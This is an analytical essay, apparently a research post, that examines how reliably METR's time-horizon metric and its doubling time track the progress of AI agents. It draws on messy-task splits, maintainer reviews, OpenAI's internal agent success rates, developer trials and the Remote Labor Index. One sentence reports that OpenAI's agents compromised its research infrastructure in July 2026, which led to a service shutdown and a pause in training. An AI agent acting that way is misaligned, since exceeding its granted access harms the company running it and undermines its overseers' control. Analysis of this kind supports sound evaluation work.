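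In METR's data, no system's failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For the five strongest systems in the first version of the suite, the results suggested that it rises instead. In version 1.1, that result disappears when Zhao keeps only tasks with human timings. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. The failure rate within each task could therefore still be constant, but the simple half-life is a poor guide to an agent's results across a whole suite.

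### Why there is no 99% horizon

An agent that fails one time in five is of little use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. According to METR, some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automating them is worthwhile. The doubling time of the 99% horizon would be a better guide to progress on such work, but nobody can measure it with current task sets.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires many tasks. A system that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three tasks in 300, and METR estimates that METR would need roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Version 1.1 had 228 tasks altogether. The tasks must also be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

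Extending the fitted curve doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends almost entirely on which curve is used. For Opus 4.5, METR's logistic formula with the slope above gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while Ord's half-life model gives about 4 minutes. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the measured results about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic.

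METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. That is plausible if the success curve keeps its shape as systems improve. But rare failures on easy tasks, such as those from a misread instruction, may have different causes from failures on harder tasks, and developers could spend years extending the 50% horizon without removing those causes.

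## Does AI improve as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones?

Messiness means the features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and other people. If messiness shortens every system's horizon by the same factor, AI will be worse at messy tasks but will improve at them just as fast. The simplest way to check is to sort a benchmark's tasks by messiness and see whether progress is slower on the messier ones.

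### Sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that distinguish hard real-world tasks from most tasks in METR's suite. These include whether the task is novel, whether it requires careful use of a limited resource, and whether the environment changes on its own. They scored the messiness of each task that takes people a minute or more by counting how many of the features it had. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16.

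Kwa and colleagues split a set of tasks into a messier half and a neater half and compared how successive AI systems did on each. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, although systems did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of similar length.

This is direct evidence for a constant gap, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features, and few tasks were very messy, even in the messier half. The features could also make each other worse. For example, a changing environment is harder to cope with when mistakes have serious consequences. Few tasks in the suite have many of the features, so the results can't show how much difficulty the combination adds.

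The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure success. Suppose success rates rise from 50% to 70% on neat tasks and from 5% to 25% on messy ones. Both rise by 20 percentage points, but on the logistic scale the increase is 0.8 units for the neat tasks and 1.8 for the messy ones. Similar trends in percentage points could therefore mean that ability was growing faster on the messier half, where success rates were lower.

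Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. Recovering from mistakes is useful in messy work, so at least some of the progress should help there. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, although o1's failures came on harder tasks. Agents also still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

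### Witkin's objection

No system succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. Witkin argues that these tasks are the closest to real software work, so this should have been METR's main result. Witkin also argues that the chart would have had far less influence if METR had publicised this result instead.

AI's weaker performance on messy tasks is a strong objection to using METR's horizons to measure what AI could do at work in early 2025, but it gives little reason to doubt the measured rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. If they are right, a chart of the messier half alone would show a lower line with about the same slope.

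In its January 2026 note, a general response to critics, METR also defends the slope rather than the level, but it mentions a problem that could affect the slope. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. Such a suite will contain few tasks of the kinds AI is learning slowly, so its doubling time may be shorter than that for software work as a whole.

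Witkin also raises concerns about leaked answers and the human times. HCAST supplies most of METR's longer tasks, and around 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions that AI systems may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite. Of those, eleven have public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves are public. Leaked answers make progress look faster only if they help newer systems more than older ones, which could well be true, but we can't tell from a count of public tasks.

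The human completion times come from only about three successful attempts per task. METR recruited the test-takers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them \$50 to \$100 an hour. Witkin points out that they therefore earned more by working slowly, though they could also earn bonuses of \$25 to \$150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully. The payments would distort the measured rate of AI progress only if they affected long tasks differently from short ones.

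Kwa and colleagues suspect an error that does grow with task length, but in the opposite direction. People often failed at the longest tasks, partly because the pay scheme rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early. METR counts only successful attempts, which tend to be faster, so the longest tasks probably take people longer than their recorded times. If so, METR has underestimated recent progress.

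### The same method in other fields

METR's suite covers software and research, so another check is to calculate horizons for other kinds of work. SWE-bench Verified gave a doubling time of about 70 days, which was probably too short. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks from several fields. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months.

Exponential growth therefore also occurs outside METR's tasks, but its speed varies widely. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows only 1.6-fold. Some of this spread probably arises because some benchmarks had better data than others on how long humans take on the tasks, but applying METR's doubling time to another field is still very risky.

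Horizon lengths differ even more. METR's note says that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note attributes this partly to poor perception. Computer use would need 5.3 to 6.6 doublings to reach today's software horizon, which would take about two years at a doubling time of four months, or 7.5 to 9.5 years at 17 months.

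On some benchmarks, the method doesn't work at all because longer tasks aren't harder for AI. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs that paid more than \$1 million in total. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of success, even though price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes. According to METR's note, the reason is still unclear.

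If success rate doesn't depend on task length, there is no time horizon to measure. A system that succeeds at 60% of jobs, whatever their length, never drops to 50%. If its successor succeeds at 70%, AI has improved, but the improvement can't be expressed as a doubling time.

### When people judge the same work

Fields differ from each other in many ways at once, so a cleaner comparison is to have both an automatic test and a person judge the same piece of AI-written code. The task and the system stay the same, and only the standard of success changes.

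Kwa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with repairs to METR's own software, which the regular maintainers scored by hand. A solution got 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. Averaged over six problems, GPT-4o scored 0.06, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.24 and o1 0.29. All three systems scored zero or close to it on four of the problems. An outside contractor also struggled with one of those four, scoring only 0.25 after 113 minutes.

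In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with its own reviews of code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 tasks. Its reviewers checked four solutions that had passed the tests and found none good enough to use. Because METR studied only one system, the comparison could not show how this gap between test results and reviews changed over time.

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project). The changes came from five systems released between June 2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

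In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This seems fair, because in a side check of 27 problems where the AI's code had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted a solution to only one.

Maintainers also disagree with one another about which changes are good enough to merge. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each system's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

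On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test score. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other parts of the program or not solving the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the systems couldn't write acceptable code. The systems had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style faults.

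The rates are much less certain. The test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate, with a standard error of 5.5. That difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it depends on which data METR includes.

| Data | Test score minus merge rate, in points | How much faster the test score rose, in points a year | Standard error of the difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
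| All five systems, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five systems, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only systems that set a record, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest project only, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Every row shows a gap between performance on neat tasks and performance on messy ones. The difference in how fast performance improved is small and very uncertain for the record-setting systems, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

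Even the 9.6 points don't have to mean that maintainers were accepting a smaller proportion of the changes that passed the tests, which is what matters for a forecast. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the test score averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while the adjusted merge rate averaged about 33% and rose by about 18. The merge rate was therefore 0.58 times the test score on average, and it rose 0.66 times as fast. If maintainers had always accepted the same proportion of passing changes, the merge rate would also have risen by fewer points a year than the test score. The figures fit a constant proportion about as well as they fit a growing problem with quality.

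METR also converted both sets of results into 50% horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each repair takes. The last column shows the ratio of the two rounded horizons.

| System | Release | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
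| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

From the first system to the last, the horizon measured by tests doubled 3.6 times, and the horizon measured by maintainers' judgments doubled twice. The gap between them widened almost entirely before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between that system and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio of the first horizon to the second rose only from 5 to 6, though it was much higher for GPT-5, which came in between.

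The horizons are also rough. SWE-bench Verified gives repair times only in broad bands, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to get some of these values. METR estimates that the doubling time was 9.8 months shorter when the horizon was based on tests than when it was based on maintainers' judgments, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR considers this result too noisy to take seriously as evidence about the rate.

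*Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a gloomier conclusion from the same data. It looks only at the merge rates and finds a possible step up towards the end of 2024 and no sign of improvement since early 2025. The data allow that reading, but they cover only four systems released over seven months. The number of changes that passed the tests also rose only slightly, from 60 for Claude Opus 4 to 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither measure showed much progress to compare.

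Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes suggest that merge rates may lag behind test scores rather than grow permanently more slowly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely moved, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. The merge rate doesn't show the first of these improvements, because a change that fails only on quality is still rejected. GPT-5's code was much lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code, which helps explain why its time horizon is short when maintainers judge the work. It also shows how much a trend across five systems can depend on which companies made them.

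The repairs in the March study were also small. The human-written versions altered about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. The March study didn't include large changes, which might give maintainers more to object to, or let AI systems revise their work in response to comments, which might satisfy maintainers more often.

### Tasks that call for judgement

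Code can be tested, even if passing the tests isn't enough, but many research decisions, such as which experiment is worth running, have no test at all. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting existing software or looking for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. This finding also compares levels of performance over a short period, rather than rates of improvement.

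Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The task is a fair sample of METR's own work, and the scorers would know whether they could use the result.

However, some evidence suggests that models are improving at evaluation design. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than usefulness, since none of the designs was useful.

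So AI improved at this task over the year, but the ratings are only ordinal and can't tell us how fast.

Another task in the update was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for questions with no agreed answer. It is based on the idea that people who disagree about a philosophical question can still often agree on whether a particular objection is good. METR (2026) had used the dataset in September as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

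The dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several separate measures, including how central a point it attacks, how strongly it attacks that point, and how good it is overall. One expert, Emery Cooper, rated almost all of the critiques. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

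One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, because the beliefs it calls true include beliefs about what people ought to do.

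One of the scoring rules checks whether a model ranks critiques of the same argument in the same order as the expert, and it penalises a mistake more when the expert's ratings are further apart. Suppose the expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A model that swaps the best two gets one of the three pairwise comparisons wrong. The expert's ratings for that pair differ by 0.4, so the error is 0.4 divided by 3, or 0.13. A model that reverses the whole order has an error of 0.53. The final score is the average over all arguments.

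The standard here is an expert's opinion, so a natural way to score a person is by how well their ratings match the expert's. Experts can agree closely, as when four of them rated one critique of an argument about voting at 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 overall. But they don't always agree, and Cooper and colleagues accept that some of the ratings are subjective, which limits how high any person or model could score.

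Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability did better on the dataset. This suggests that philosophical judgement improves as general ability does, though not necessarily at the same rate. Letting models reason at length before answering didn't usually help. Long reasoning has greatly improved coding and mathematics, so philosophical judgement may have gained less from the recent speed-up in AI progress. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may benefit more from long reasoning.

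Rising scores on the dataset could also be misleading. The critiques written by AI models are mostly weak, and the long ones written by the experts are mostly strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without judging the argument. If newer models are better at recognising the writing style, the measured rate of progress will be too high.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to spend time on every answer, so there will be fewer results than on a benchmark that a program can mark. The experts' standards may also change as they see better work. The same people could instead score old and new models' answers together, without knowing which is which. That would at least show whether the new answers are better.

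## Does the measured rate match what happens in actual work?

Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how often agents succeed at the jobs their own researchers give them. Nobody designed these jobs as tests, so the figures come closer than any benchmark to showing how capability grows in actual work. OpenAI's figures cover most of 2026, while Google DeepMind's cover a single period.

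### How OpenAI counts successes

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and calculated a success rate for each group from January to July. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

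Leaving out uncertain outcomes favours work that is easy to check. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a crash, it is easy to see whether the program runs afterwards. If the researcher asks for ideas about why a model learns slowly, the session may not show whether the answer was good. So even this record of actual work probably omits some of the messiest requests.

Many of the successes also depended on human help. In the six months before the report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the intern works under human direction.

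OpenAI's November report instead gives success rates for agents working on their own, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes as tasks completed without human intervention. Joining the two reports into one series would be a mistake, because excluding every success that needed help would more than halve the rate on long tasks even if the agents stayed the same. The November figures have their own baseline, from March.

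| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These four percentages give a rough rate without a fitted curve. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks, and by October they succeeded at 35% of tasks about twice as long. If longer tasks are harder, the length of task that agents complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Real capability at OpenAI therefore seems to have grown at least as fast as METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, unless the mix of tasks or the way of judging them changed.

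### Naam's case for a widening gap

Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's records by looking at the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. He estimates this horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He compares these estimates with the horizons he would expect from recent models' ECI scores, given that the 80% horizon in METR's data doubles with each gain of about five points on the index. The expected horizon is 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google, which implies expected horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

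Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company's data give directly, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the size of this adjustment makes little difference to his overall conclusions.

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam claims that the gap is growing, which would be more serious. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have under METR's trend or in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over most programming. He estimates that the scenario originally forecast task lengths more than 100 times the real figure.

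Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to test this claim. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, although some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Four months is a short time to measure a trend. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would slightly more than double between June and October, which is barely more than the usual margin of error on a single horizon estimate. OpenAI's summer was also unusual, and events there may have temporarily slowed the spread of better agents inside the company. After finding on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.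 In August it restricted where researchers could run its Astra model.

### A rough calculation from two groups of tasks

Neither OpenAI nor Naam has published the following calculation, which applies METR's logistic formula to only the four percentages above. It assumes that all tasks in a group have the same length, the group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This is 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and twice as long, 5.66 hours, for the longer ones.

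In March, success rates of 23% and 13% correspond to log-odds of −1.21 and −1.90. The difference gives a slope $b$ of 0.69 per doubling. Log-odds reach zero about 1.74 doublings below 2.83 hours, so the 50% horizon is

$$\frac{170\text{ minutes}}{2^{1.74}} \approx 51\text{ minutes}.$$

The 80% horizon lies another $1.39/0.69$, or two, doublings lower, at about 13 minutes.

In October, the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, so the slope was only 0.46. The same steps give a 50% horizon of about 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, but the 80% horizon grew more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months.

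On this reading, Naam seems to be right about the 80% horizon. At METR's latest trend, a horizon would grow almost fourfold in seven months. The real 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, somewhat slower than the trend but within the margin of error. The real 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. If those figures are accurate, the gap at 80% success roughly tripled between March and October.

But the slow growth at 80% depends almost entirely on the change in slope. If the slope was the same in both months, an assumption that METR found gave the best predictions for its own task suite, the best-fitting slope is about 0.58. Both horizons then double every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's latest rate. This shared slope gives success rates of 22% and 14% for March and 47% and 34% for October, all within about 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's figures.

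Requests that no agent could complete would also change the result. Suppose 15% of requests in every group were impossible or too ambiguous to complete. Dividing each success rate by 0.85 gives the rate on the remaining requests. This correction shortens the doubling time of the 80% horizon from 19 months to about seven, even though the proportion of such requests is the same in every group.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
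|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 to 133 minutes | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One shared slope | 37 to 150 minutes | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Separate slopes, 15% of requests impossible | 65 to 211 minutes | 4.1 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7.3 months |

Impossible requests lower the measured success rates of strong agents more than those of weak ones. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent that would succeed at 20% of possible requests loses 3 percentage points, while one that would succeed at 80% loses 12. As agents improve, the same proportion of impossible requests hides more of the improvement.

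Random error could also change the estimate substantially. If agents had succeeded at 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the separate-slope calculation would give an 80% horizon of 32 minutes instead of 16. Worse results on long tasks would make the agents look more reliable on short ones, because the line would be steeper and rise faster as tasks get shorter. If the 35% success rate came from only 50 sessions, the minimum in OpenAI's September charts, its 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 points. OpenAI probably had many more sessions than that, but an error of four points would be enough to double the horizon.

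Two groups aren't enough to check the shape of the logistic curve, since a straight line passes through any two points. They also provide no direct evidence about success on 16-minute tasks, which are more than three doublings shorter than the 2.83-hour midpoint. OpenAI's monthly charts cover more task lengths, so Naam's estimate of the level at OpenAI has better support than this calculation. But the evidence that the gap is widening is still weak. Going from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes almost five doublings. That would take about a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, and more than seven years if it doubles every 19 months.

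### Changes in the tasks themselves

OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work to agents, so its success rates may understate how much the agents have improved.

The mix could also have shifted the other way, toward tasks that agents do well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Between January and August, the agents' output grew notably in monitoring training runs and giving technical help, and agents do especially well at both. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 72% for technical questions, but only 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

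The mix of tasks would have to shift very far to explain the whole rise. In OpenAI's breakdown, the success rate was highest for monitoring, at 79%, and lowest for code for running finished models, at 25%. If both rates stayed fixed, researchers would have to switch about 43 of every 100 tasks from the worst kind to the best to raise overall success by 23 points, the increase seen on two-to-four-hour tasks. A shift that large seems unlikely among tasks of similar length, though a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

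The amount of supervision probably changed as well. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16. Someone watching 16 agents has less time to correct each one. Some tasks that used to count as assisted successes may now count as unassisted successes because nobody stepped in, while others may fail for lack of a one-minute correction. The net effect could be to raise or lower the autonomous success rate.

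### Whose hours?

The classifier's time estimates add two more problems. One is random error, which puts some tasks in the wrong length group. This makes the groups look more alike than they are and flattens the fitted line. If one task in ten in each group belonged in the other, correcting for this would raise the 80% horizon in the separate-slope calculation from 13 to 23 minutes in March and from 16 to 28 minutes in October. The horizon would be much longer, but it would still take about two years to double. Random error could therefore explain part of the gap that Naam measures, but not why it might be growing.

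The other problem is that the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR's human times come from people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on one set of repairs. A classifier reading an OpenAI researcher's request might estimate how long that researcher would need. If so, OpenAI's 16 minutes could correspond to between 80 minutes and five hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster, but points out that this still leaves a gap.

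Neither explanation is certain, because OpenAI's September report defines difficulty only as the estimated time "a human" would take. The measured rate depends on whether the classifier based its estimates on the same kind of person from March to October. If OpenAI switched to a newer classifier halfway through, and the new one gave longer estimates, tasks would move into groups with longer times and the horizon would appear to grow. Running the same classifier on sessions from every month would remove this source of error, and timing researchers on a sample of the same tasks would show how large the remaining errors are.

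### The parts of research outside the success rate

Success on single tasks is only part of how a company makes progress. OpenAI warns that its overall research pace probably won't match its figures for coding and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the available computing power had also grown.

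Usage figures are an even poorer guide to capability. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Usage therefore doubled about every six weeks, much faster than the horizon grows under any interpretation of OpenAI's success rates. Researchers may use agents more because the agents are better, because they have learned to run several at once, or because the company lets them spend more.

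Posts to a main internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support have declined during 2026, a trend that does not depend on an AI classifier. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the traffic. Several teams also saw fewer people come to their help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. This supports the high success rate on technical questions, but a drop in questions can't be converted into a doubling time.

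The evidence on judgement, the most likely bottleneck, comes from interviews. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models had come from. Those working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

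These interviews suggest that AI is contributing more to ideas in at least one area, but they don't measure how fast this is changing. Other researchers told OpenAI that agents still lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close checking.

### METR's trials with programmers

Success rates don't measure how much time agents save. METR measured this by having experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). AI systems were already completing tasks of up to an hour on METR's suite about half the time, so the trial suggests that benchmarks are an unreliable guide to usefulness.

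In August 2025, METR started a second trial, with newer tools and more developers, that could have shown how fast the effect was changing. Among developers from the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The estimates for the returning developers imply that a task that takes an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it in the first trial and 49 in the second, a rise of about 45% in working speed with AI relative to working without it. But METR (2026) considers the second trial an unreliable guide to the current effect, because many more developers declined to take part as they did not want to work without AI, and some participants held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up those tasks.

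Both kinds of selection probably make AI look less useful than it is, since they remove the people and tasks it helps most. They also make the trend hard to measure, because the bias is likely to grow as the tools improve. If METR repeated the trial every six months, more developers would decline to take part after each improvement, and the measured benefit could rise slowly or level off while the true benefit kept growing. Asking developers how much time they save doesn't solve this. Some reported very large savings, but METR had found in the first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

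Trials that time each task separately can also mismeasure the productivity of developers who run several agents at once. Suppose a developer used to finish four tasks one after another, taking an hour on each. With four agents running together, each task might take two hours from start to finish, but all four would be done in two hours instead of four. The trial could record a 100% slowdown even though the developer's hourly output had doubled.

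The trials therefore show that AI's effect on developers' speed lagged well behind its benchmark performance in early 2025, and they suggest that the effect then improved. They don't give a rate of improvement to compare with METR's doubling time. As an alternative, METR is exploring automated analysis of agents' transcripts. This wouldn't require developers to give up AI, but it would raise the same questions as OpenAI's records about the choice of tasks and the guesses of how long they would take humans.

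### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives every agent the same projects, so changes in task choice don't affect its scores. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance jobs that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. This standard is stricter and messier than passing a program's tests, because the whole piece of work has to be acceptable.

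The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Over those 13 months, the top score rose by 3.3 in log-odds, or about 0.25 a month. At OpenAI, the gains from March to October were 0.15 a month on two-to-four-hour tasks and 0.18 on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Converting the index into a doubling time would require knowing how quickly success falls as projects get longer. The same step in log-odds may also represent different amounts of progress on different sets of tasks. The monthly figure also depends heavily on the best system. If the end point were the score of about 21% that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got in Anthropic's comparison, the gain would be 0.18 a month.

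Progress on complete, human-judged projects was rapid, even allowing for error in the extremely low starting score. If the true figure in October 2025 had been 5% instead of 2.5%, the gain to 41.3% would still be 0.20 a month. Anyone who inferred from the 2.5% that agents were improving slowly at real work would have badly underestimated the following year's progress.

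## What must stay fixed in the benchmark itself?

The Remote Labor Index gives every agent the same projects, but keeping a benchmark the same for years is harder. Since 2025, METR has added and removed tasks, corrected its figures for how long tasks take humans, and replaced the software that runs its tests, while its longest tasks have become too short to measure the best systems.

Like the benchmark-to-use gap, such faults distort a rate only if they affect old and new systems differently. If the oldest system's measured horizon is right and the newest system's is twice as long as it should be, three true doublings in a year look like four, and the doubling time appears to be three months instead of four.

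### When the tasks run out

On most benchmarks, scores bunch together near the ceiling. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher. With time horizons, the margin of error grows near the ceiling instead.

METR needs failures on long tasks to find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the suite are ten that take 16 hours each. A logistic curve through its success rates at one hour and 16 hours would cross 50% at very different task lengths depending on how many of those ten tasks it solves.

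| 16-hour tasks solved, out of 10 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 25 hours |
| 7 | 49 hours |
| 8 | 189 hours |

Each extra success flattens the curve, so the point where it falls to 50% moves further past the longest task. If Elm solved all ten, the curve wouldn't fall at all and there would be no horizon.

METR came close to this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours. Becker was referring to an estimate of 14.5 hours, probably METR's figure before it corrected an error in March.

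We can see what this does to a rate by measuring a year's growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Kwa and colleagues put at about 50 minutes in February 2025.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Growth in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| 12 hours | 14-fold | 3.1 months |
| 66 hours | 79-fold | 1.9 months |

The rate is somewhat less uncertain than this. Systems tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, so METR considers comparisons between them slightly more precise than the horizons themselves. METR also fits its trend line to many systems. But we can't tell from these data whether progress that year was a little or much faster than before.

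On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Going from 50 minutes in February 2025 to 16 hours in May 2026 takes 4.3 doublings in 15 months, or one every 3.5 months. Because 16 hours is a minimum, the actual doubling time could be shorter, but the suite couldn't measure how much shorter.

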